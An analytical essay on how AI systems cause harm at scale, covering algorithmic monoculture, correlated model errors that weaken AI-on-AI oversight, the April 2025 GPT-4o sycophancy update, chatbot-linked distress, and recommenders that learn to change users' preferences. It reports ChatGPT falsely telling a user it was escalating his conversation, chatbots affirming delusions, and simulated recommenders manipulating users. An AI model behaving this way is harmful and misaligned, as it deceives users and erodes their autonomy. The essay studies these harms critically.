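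Model-platform integration is the use of AI inside a large platform, where distribution multiplies the harm. For example, Grok, a chatbot built into X, produced many sexual images of people without their consent on a network that could spread them immediately. Model-institution integration is the use of AI inside government, finance or law enforcement. A predictive policing program trained on biased records may send more officers to the same districts, where they record more offences that appear to confirm the prediction.

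MiDAS belongs at the institutional level, but it is doubtful whether the harm it caused was systemic. Hacker and colleagues assess systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether it includes collective harm beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it is irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread. MiDAS did irreversible harm, since a refund does not undo a foreclosure, but the harm did not spread far. Other states' benefits were unaffected, and lenders and landlords felt the effects mainly through the people the agency had accused. So a system can be deeply integrated without posing much systemic risk, and a regulator who looked only for systemic risk might have missed one of the worst documented failures of automated government.

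None of the four levels requires an advanced model, which is part of these authors' objection to the EU's AI Act. The levels also overlap. If many hospitals used the same model through software from several vendors, it would raise concerns at both the single-model and the institutional level.

### How a better shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions

The single-model and multi-model levels both involve monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, so their errors coincide. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a field of genetically identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced.

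In their model, two firms rank the same pool of applicants, and each in turn hires the highest-ranked person still available. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the result arises. One applicant is outstanding and the rest are interchangeable. Each firm has a recruiter who recognises the outstanding applicant 70% of the time and otherwise ranks her last, and the two recruiters make their mistakes independently. Both firms can also buy the same algorithm, which recognises her 85% of the time. A coin toss decides who hires first.

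If both firms rely on recruiters, a firm that goes first hires her 70% of the time. A firm that goes second can still hire her if the other firm's recruiter missed her (30%) and its own does not (70%). Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 45.5%. If both use the algorithm, the second firm never hires her, because a ranking that misses her for the first firm also misses her for the second. Each firm's chance is then 0.5 × 0.85 = 42.5%.

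| A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

The firm does better with the algorithm in either column. Both firms will therefore buy it, and both will end up with a lower chance than if neither had. The applicant's chance of being hired by someone also falls, from 91% to 85%. The firms now judge her by a more accurate method, but a second recruiter no longer catches some of the first one's mistakes.

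The result depends on the accuracy rates, since an algorithm that recognised her more than 91% of the time would beat the two recruiters even if both firms used it. It also depends on the recruiters making independent mistakes. Recruiters who went to the same universities and share the same prejudices may often overlook the same people, a form of monoculture that existed before computers. The theorem shows that testing accuracy for a single user, as most tests of AI systems do, can't settle whether wide adoption would improve decisions overall.

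### Whether different models make different mistakes

The evidence suggests that buying from several developers does less to prevent monoculture than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

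Some of that agreement must come from the questions, since test writers include tempting wrong answers and two people working independently will often choose the same one. But the study also found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, which the questions alone would not explain. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy and likewise found that more capable models' mistakes were becoming more alike.

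Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier and are worth repeating on current ones. If the pattern has continued, then as models improve, an institution that checks one model's work with another gets fewer mistakes from the first model, but the second catches a smaller share of them.

### One provider or many

Relying on a single provider changes how failures are distributed, even when that provider is no less reliable than its competitors. Suppose 100 benefits offices each have a 1% chance of a system failure on a given day. They could all use the same provider, or each could use a different one, with independent failures.

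| | One shared provider | 100 independent providers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of office failures in a year | 365 | 365 |
| Days a year with at least one office down | About 4 | About 231 |
| Days with ten or more offices down | About 4 a year | About one in 36,000 years |
| Offices down on the worst day of a typical year | 100 | 4 or 5 |

If an office's failure harms only its own claimants, and harms them equally whether or not other offices are down, a shared provider and separate systems do the same total harm. The shared provider might even be better, since one repair fixes every office and inspectors have only one system to examine. A large provider may also afford better engineers, who would bring its failure rate below 1%.

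The case changes if staff can process claims by hand for up to nine other offices that are down. They would almost always cope if the offices used independent providers, but with one shared provider they would be overwhelmed about four days a year, because the offices that might have helped would be down too. Using different providers is worthwhile when harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it does when emergency services, spare staff or public confidence can withstand a few failures but not a hundred.

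Real providers lie somewhere between these two arrangements. If half of each office's failures came from something all 100 offices shared, such as a cloud company, they would still all go down together on about two days a year, however many providers they used. A regulator therefore needs to know what the providers themselves depend on, which is why the EU's list of critical suppliers includes cloud companies as well as firms that sell software to banks.

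Outages are easier to guard against than wrong answers, because a backup running on separate machines can take over during an outage. A benefits office might keep a second AI supplier under contract and switch to it within an hour of a breakdown. But if both suppliers' models misread the same kind of payslip, the same claimants would go without money whichever supplier the office used.

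## Why scale of use might make a small fault serious

The case for ranking AI systems by reach starts with simple arithmetic. The harm to expect from a system over some period is

expected harm = N × p × s

where N is the number of times people use the system in that period, p is the chance that one use causes harm, and s is how bad the harm is, on average, when it happens. The most popular systems have vastly more uses than the rest. A small fault in a popular system can therefore do more harm than a large fault in one that few people use.

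In mid-2025 ChatGPT's users were sending it 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to an Axios figure in TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. Suppose that 300 researchers at a laboratory each send their own model 100 prompts a day, for a total of 30,000. If one in a hundred of that model's answers does harm, there are 300 harmful answers a day. If only one in a million of ChatGPT's answers does harm, there are 2,500. ChatGPT would be ten thousand times less likely to do harm per answer but would still do about eight times as much harm in total, provided the harms are equally bad. The two would do equal harm only if p × s were about 83,000 times higher for the laboratory's model.

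The conclusion follows if the premises are true. People who reject it usually doubt the numbers in the formula, or doubt that multiplying them is the right way to compare harms.

### What a clean test can rule out

Finding and removing faults before release is harder for a system with a billion users, because a test that is big enough for a small product may be far too small for a large one.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, but the test doesn't rule out a rate just below it. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n trials with no failures.

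This limit allows about three failures for a system that will hold 10,000 conversations in its lifetime, and 300,000 for one that will hold a billion. The real number could also be zero, and the developer can't tell from the test. Lowering the limit to 1,000 failures in a billion conversations would take 3 million test conversations without a failure, and a person or another model would have to judge every one.

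The rule assumes the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Developers often pick hard cases, in which case the true rate may be well below the limit. But users do things no tester thought of, which could push the rate above it.

A pass-or-fail test counts a prompt as safe if the model refuses it, but a model that gets the same prompt 1,000 times may answer it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the probability that a model would answer each prompt. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger, so they could fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. From 900 prompts asking for instructions for making dangerous substances, they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

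That is much better than assuming that a model is safe because testing found no faults, but their forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were still too low about a third of the time, and a low forecast can lead a developer to release a faulty model. They also tested the method only over increases of up to a thousandfold. A billion conversations is a hundred thousand times as many as 10,000, so a developer would need to start with about a million test conversations to stay within that range.

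### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests can also miss common faults. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea and supported outright delusions. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

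According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably pulled the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

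Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease. Ten times as many trial users would not have helped without a test for sycophancy, since they would presumably have liked the model too.

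By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Based on TechRadar's figures for the months before and after, ChatGPT was receiving between 1 billion and 2.5 billion prompts a day at the time, so the flawed version probably answered billions of them.

The speed of the correction counts against the argument from scale. With so many people using the model, complaints came in within days, and one rollback fixed the problem for everyone. A fault in a system with 300 users might go unnoticed for months. But a large user base only helps in this way when users dislike the fault or outsiders can see it, and many people had enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update harmed. In the formula's terms, N was enormous and the model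 misbehaved often, but nobody knows how much of the misbehaviour did harm or how bad the harm was.

### ChatGPT users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The last column of this table applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users that DoNews reported in December 2026.

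| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is based on a guess that the shares have not changed. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap and can't be added together. For suicide, the message column uses a looser definition than the user column because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

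Shares this small are hard to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the company's detection system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 healthy users. Those false alarms would make up 0.05% of all users, so fewer than a third of the 0.07% with apparent psychosis or mania would be real cases. The system also misses some people in danger, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the estimate.

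The gap between the user and message columns matters for the formula, because counting each message as a use, rather than each user's week, makes p several times smaller and N much larger. Counting users is better for harms that build up slowly, since it makes little sense to ask which message caused them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged a user, Allan Brooks, for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review.

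### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

OpenAI's figures describe the state of the users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also examined what a chatbot did, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

They call an interaction disempowering if it leaves a person with false beliefs about reality, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would count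 as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

Such severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

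They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended a relationship or confronted a supposed conspirator because of it. In 0.018%, the user had acted on Claude's guidance in a way that appeared to go against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would amount to 48,000 and 18,000 conversations daily.

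Sharma and colleagues consider these rates of actual harm a lower bound, because people who come to regret something often don't return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but classification errors could also push the figures up. Opus 4.5's ratings on a four-level scale were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Because severe cases are so rare, a few such errors would raise their rate considerably. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude, and they apply only to Claude, since other chatbots behave differently and attract different people.

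The risk varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A chatbot that many people use for programming could therefore have a larger N than a companion app and still cause less of this kind of harm.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. OpenAI suspected the same bias in the GPT-4o update. Because of this bias, a company can't count on complaints to reveal such faults, however many users it has. In the rated sample, the problem also grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users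 may have become more open about their troubles, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

### Distress among users and harm from the system

A product with a billion users will have many people in crisis among them whatever it does. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a Mental Health America figure that nearly one in four American adults had a mental illness in the past year. That figure covers every kind of mental illness, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.07%, but it shows why the number of distressed users doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

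For suicide, p is the product of three numbers: the share of users who are at risk, the chance that the chatbot answers one of them badly, and the chance that a bad answer makes things worse. OpenAI's 0.15% is an estimate of the first.

On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On a similar test about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If the first test's 9% error rate did apply to 1.2 million people at risk each week, 108,000 of them would get a bad answer. For ordinary use, OpenAI reported that bad answers had fallen by about 65%, but it did not give the starting rate.

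These scores are also more than a year old. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later changes that help the model detect risk as it builds up. The chance of a bad answer has therefore probably changed more since 2025 than the share of users at risk has.

The third number is the hardest to find, because it requires knowing what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. The best way to find out is to randomly assign people to different kinds of use, as OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did in the trial that accompanied OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Such trials can detect a change in average loneliness or mood, but they are poorly suited to detecting rare, severe harms. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 1,000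 participants would include, on average, fewer than one such person that week.

Case histories such as Brooks's provide some of the missing evidence. His transcripts show ChatGPT reinforcing a delusion over several weeks, so it is hard to believe that the chatbot played no part. But case histories can't show how often this happens. There is good reason to think that chatbots seriously harm some people, but there is no good estimate of how many.

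### Benefits grow with use as well

If a chatbot helps people more often than it harms them, wider use increases the help too. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions learning new skills and navigating complex healthcare systems. EMARKETER also cites a survey of 499 American adults with mental health conditions who had used chatbots or similar tools. Of these, 49% used them for mental health support, and most of that group gave accessibility and affordability as reasons. The survey is evidence that people want this help and struggle to get it elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that the help works.

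Suppose that talking to ChatGPT helps 5% of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning and harms 1%. That would be 60,000 people helped and 12,000 harmed. Someone deciding whether to withdraw ChatGPT should look at the net effect, and on these invented figures should leave it running. If the percentages were reversed, the same number of users would multiply a net harm. It can be hard to establish even whether a given change to a system helps or harms people overall, as research on social media feeds has found.

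If researchers could prevent half of the harm to the 12,000 without reducing the help to the 60,000, the work would deserve attention however large the net benefit was. The net effect matters in deciding whether to do the work mainly when a fix has drawbacks. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all might fail fewer people badly but leave many more with nobody to talk to.

How much more attention helps also depends on how much the problem already gets. More than 170 clinicians worked on OpenAI's 2025 changes. An outside researcher may add little to that effort, or may add a lot by checking results that the company has an interest in presenting well.

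### Whether small harms add up

The formula treats a million small harms as equal to one harm a million times as bad. Utilitarians generally accept this, but many other philosophers don't. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. He is in severe pain, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as his.

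Alastair Norcross defends adding harms up. He points out that most people accept speed limits high enough to kill some people, for the convenience of everyone else. Alex Voorhoeve and others hold an intermediate view, that smaller harms can together outweigh a greater one only if they are close enough to it in severity. For example, enough lost limbs might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

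It matters whether the small harms fall on different people or on the same one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a thousand torturers who each increase a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together leave the victim in agony. Even someone who refuses to add up harms across people has to count that agony as a great harm. A user may be in a similar position if a chatbot misleads them slightly many times a day for a month.

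The case for reach depends only partly on this dispute. Suppose a sycophantic update mildly flatters 500 million people and draws a thousand of them into delusions. On Scanlon's view, the mild flattery carries no weight against the delusions. But he lets numbers count when the harms are equally serious, and at the same rate, a product with ten times as many users would draw ten thousand people into delusions. Reach would therefore still raise a system's priority, because more people would be badly harmed. His view would rule out arguments based on trivial harms alone, such as a feed that wastes a minute of everyone's day.

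### How much severity can vary

In the opening example, the laboratory's model would need a p × s about 83,000 times as high as the chatbot's to do as much harm. If the two systems fail equally often, its failures would have to be about 83,000 times as severe. If a typical chatbot failure spoils someone's evening, then on a crude count of time lost, even a death at every failure of the laboratory's model would not be enough, because a life of eighty years contains only about 29,000 evenings. A death would be more than enough if the typical chatbot failure wasted only a minute, since eighty years contain about 42 million minutes.

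When each failure harms only one person, the harm per failure is limited, so it can be very hard for greater severity to outweigh a large enough difference in use. This limit doesn't apply when a single failure can harm many people at once. The case for putting capability first relies on failures of that kind, including catastrophes.

Some of these terms are also easier to estimate than others. Companies publish user numbers (N) that are probably right to within a factor of two or so. The best studies of chatbots give only the order of magnitude of p, and s often has no agreed unit. Ranking systems by N alone assumes that p × s is about the same for all of them. That is a fair first guess when comparing two general-purpose chatbots with similar users, but a poor one when comparing a chatbot with a model that can break into computer networks.

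## The case for aligning recommender systems

In the expected-harm formula, a social media feed has an enormous number of uses and normally slight harm per use, almost the opposite of a model that can break into computer networks. Some researchers still think feeds are one of the best subjects for alignment work. Feeds optimize for engagement, a measurable stand-in for what users want, and they reach billions of people. They also get little correction. Most users never touch the controls, and *What are you optimizing for?* points out that companies tend to deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread. Staff first notice the problems that affect them and their friends.

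### How a feed could gain by changing its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing what people like, so that they become more predictable, than by showing them things they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and he lists "the resurgence of fascism" among the consequences. Russell sees feeds as an early case of a general problem. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his view that nobody can write a reward that includes everything people care about and weights it correctly.

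An example with made-up numbers shows how the mechanism could work. A user opens a feed on two days and sees one item each day, either a general news story or a partisan one. On the first day, she has a 50% chance of clicking the news story and a 40% chance of clicking the partisan one. Seeing the news story doesn't change her tastes, but seeing the partisan one gives her a taste for partisan stories, so the next day her chances are 30% for news and 70% for partisan. A short-sighted recommender maximises today's clicks, while a long-sighted one maximises the total over both days.

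| Recommender | Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | News story, 50% | News story, 50% | 1.0 |
| Long-sighted | Partisan story, 40% | Partisan story, 70% | 1.1 |

The long-sighted recommender gives up a tenth of a click on the first day to gain a fifth of a click on the second. It can learn to make people partisan without being programmed to, from data in which users who saw partisan stories early went on to click more. The gain comes from having something to show a user that she will very probably click. Predictability alone would not be enough, since a user who reliably clicks nothing is predictable but worthless to the company.

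Planning ahead can also work in the user's favour. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) calls items "chocolate" if they attract people at once but reduce their engagement over time, and "kale" if they do the reverse. Suppose a lurid video has a 60% chance of a click but leaves the user so bored that no item has more than a 30% chance the next day, while a documentary has a 50% chance and leaves her interested enough that another item has a 60% chance the next day. A recommender that maximises immediate clicks would show the lurid video, for an expected total of 0.9 clicks over the two days, while one that plans for both days would show the documentary, for an expected total of 1.1. Whether a longer horizon is good for users depends on whether they keep coming back out of satisfaction or out of a habit they regret.

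In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) quotes Russell's passage at length and accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes. But zdgroff doubts that current systems do, because changing people is hard and the gain from it would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. A commenter called reallyeli offers a simpler explanation, in which the algorithm shows extreme content because it gets immediate clicks, and people become more extreme as a side effect.

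The two explanations can be impossible to tell apart from outside. If the partisan story in the example had started at 55%, both recommenders would have shown it on both days, and the user would have ended up equally partisan. But the remedies differ, because making the recommender short-sighted would solve Russell's problem but not reallyeli's. To find out which explanation applies, reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that is likely to be clicked and one that is less likely to be clicked but polarises the people who click it, which is roughly the choice on day 1 of the example.

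### Simulated recommenders that change their users

Even where Russell is right, making a recommender short-sighted may not be enough. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that training can act on. A short-sighted program is not rewarded for tomorrow's clicks, so the incentive to change its users stays hidden. They tested this with a game in which a program chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A program trained to maximize only its current round's score should always defect, and with ordinary training the programs nearly always did.

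Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of training, which ran many programs side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With a large enough population, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program's own reward still covered only the short term, but the outer loop favoured programs whose earlier actions had raised their later scores. In a toy news recommender, the same outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the simulated users to change somewhat anyway, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop increased the change. Moving the programs between environments, so that none could benefit from its own past actions, largely fixed the problem in the game but not in the news recommender.

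A company that runs two versions of its feed for several months and keeps the one with more returning users is applying an outer selection loop. Even if each version only predicts the next click, the company could end up selecting the one that makes people easier to please.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning. These systems are designed to learn by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time. Under the paper's definition, a system engages in user tampering if it exploits its influence over users, meaning that the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on what people like.

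Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Drawing on research on polarisation, they assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side would make users keener on their own side. With left-wing users, the trained system spent about the first quarter of the session identifying their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. Then it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user centrist articles throughout.

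A much simpler method performed about as well. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system kept settling on the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one did nearly as well. The result also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a company could forbid the manipulation without losing much.

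In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure and prevent the changes that recommenders cause in users' tastes. They scored each recommender by how much its simulated users engaged. They then scored the same items by users' initial tastes, and by the tastes users would have developed with a feed of random items, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

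| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-sighted, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users would have found the recommended items worthless before it changed their preferences. The short-sighted one changed preferences in the same direction, though less. Adding the penalty largely prevented the change and cut the long-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that as a slight expense, though a company that sells advertising probably wouldn't consider it slight.

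All three studies used simulated people. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed their simulation to give a long-sighted recommender an incentive to manipulate users, and they say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have. Real users may also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice that a feed is steering them and adjust what they consume, which can stop the drift in that model. The simulations show that standard training methods will find a way to change users if one exists and is rewarded, but they don't show how often one exists with real people.

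### Whether real feeds look ahead

At least one of the largest feeds optimises for longer-term engagement. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube of a system that maximised each user's total engagement over a period of days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews other live tests of reinforcement learning at YouTube. Those tests altered only parts of the recommender and changed watch time by less than 1%.

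YouTube later began ranking videos on its main pages by their predicted long-term effect on user satisfaction. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates how much more satisfaction a user will get from the whole platform after clicking on a video than after leaving the page. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a refinement added 0.66%. A video would rank higher if it changed people in a way that raised this measure over the following days, even if they would not have approved of the change.

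This system is still far from one that plots to radicalise people. The ranking model has only about ten thousand parameters and learns from the past few days of behaviour, so it would have difficulty detecting an effect that took months to raise its reward. That reward measures satisfaction, which probably reflects what people want better than clicks do. The small gains also fit zdgroff's guess that planning ahead adds little, although they don't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

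According to Wu and colleagues, most other platforms, including Meta's and Pinterest's, rank posts as X does, by adding up weighted predictions of immediate behaviour. This formula does not account for how a post might affect users' later behaviour, so it creates no incentive to influence that behaviour. But the companies also tune the weights, and if they judge the results by how many people are still using the app months later, the tuning could reintroduce that incentive.

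### Vendrov and Nixon's estimate

A feed could waste a great deal of people's time even if it never changed their tastes. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon tried to estimate how much that wasted time matters. The forum is a website for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources.

Vendrov and Nixon base their estimate on the time people spent on Facebook (about 1 billion hours a day), YouTube (about the same) and Netflix (140 million hours a day). They use a total of 2.4 billion hours a day, though these figures add up to only about 2.1 billion. Since 2.4 billion hours is 100 million days, people were spending 100 million years on these services every year. They assume that this time is 1% worse than it would be with aligned recommenders, which gives a loss of 1 million quality-adjusted life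 years (QALYs) a year, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. For someone who spends two hours a day on feeds, a 1% loss is equivalent to losing about seven hours a year.

Their median guess is that 10 to 30 people doing research for three to five years could bring aligned recommenders forward by three years. The last column of this table divides three years of avoided losses by 150 person-years, the largest version of that effort (30 people for five years).

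| Assumed loss of wellbeing | QALYs lost a year, from 2.4 billion hours a day | QALYs lost a year, from 2.14 billion hours a day | QALYs saved per year of one researcher's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 8.9 million | 200,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 890,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 89,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 8,900 | 200 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the addition hardly changes the estimate, which depends far more on the 1% figure. Vendrov and Nixon call that figure conservative but give no measurement to support it. They say the true loss could easily be 100 times higher or lower, which gives a range of 10,000 to 100 million QALYs a year. Time on feeds alone can't account for the top of that range, because every hour would have to be a total loss. The loss would also have to include effects on the rest of people's lives, such as their health or relationships.

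The research would still be very valuable if the loss were much smaller than 1%. A researcher who saved 200 years of healthy life with one year of work would have done extremely well. But there has to be some loss, and the research has to make the solution arrive sooner. Vendrov and Nixon estimate a roughly 30% chance that their model of how this would happen is badly wrong.

Vendrov and Nixon thought that aligning recommender systems would do more good by helping to align advanced AI than through its direct benefits. Researchers could test ideas quickly on recommenders because these systems received plentiful feedback from real people and constant attacks from skilled opponents, such as intelligence agencies trying to sway elections. Using a logarithmic scale from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Vendrov and Nixon gave the direct benefit 20 to 23 points and the benefit to advanced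 AI 23 to 26. Judging by how they converted QALYs into points, two points are worth a factor of ten, so a gap of three points makes the second benefit about thirty times as large.

Vendrov and Nixon's underlying figures don't support so large a gap. They put the loss from AI risk at 3 billion QALYs a year and guess that work on recommenders would reduce it by 0.01% to 0.1%, or 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year. They also think that doubling the effort on recommenders could solve a large part of the direct problem, perhaps all of it, saving up to 1 million. These two benefits are of similar size. The scores differ more because they understate how much harder Vendrov and Nixon thought it would be to reduce AI risk. Vendrov warned that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

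### Hoang's case for making feeds the top priority

In 2020 the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang argued on the same forum that aligning today's large-scale algorithms should be the greatest priority, even for people who worry mainly about advanced AI. He reasoned that almost every good cause depends on people having good information, and algorithms now decide what information they get. He singled out YouTube, where 2 billion people watched a billion hours a day and recommendations accounted for 70% of the viewing. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018 although a vaccine exists. If better recommendations had prevented a tenth of those deaths, they would have saved 14,000 lives. He also thought scientists, engineers and politicians would be easier to recruit for a problem they could already see, and that the work would be good practice for harder alignment problems.

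Several readers objected that Hoang had not compared aligning recommender systems with any other cause. One pointed out that poor countries already have well-understood ways to improve health that don't need a better YouTube. Hoang answered that the influence of recommenders is hard to quantify but that the scale of the problem matches that of any other cause. He admitted that a near-perfect recommender was out of reach and hoped for many small improvements instead.

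Another reader questioned whose values such a recommender would serve. Hoang had hoped that it would draw attention to animal suffering and the long-term future, but the average meat-eater probably doesn't want videos about factory farms. Socialists and libertarians could equally say that an aligned recommender would spread their ideas. This objection seriously weakens the claim that aligning feeds should come first because it helps every cause. It applies less to the measles example, since nearly all viewers want their children to stay healthy. But many of the other benefits that Hoang lists would come from aligning the feed with Hoang's own values.

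### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Vendrov and Nixon by checking their evidence of harm. They had given four links to support their claim that recommenders damage relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalise people. Two led to news articles, which Shah disregards on principle. The third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm and, if anything, described people using Facebook to keep up relationships. The fourth reported that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but Shah said email could just as easily be to blame as recommenders. He was unsure whether there was a major problem.

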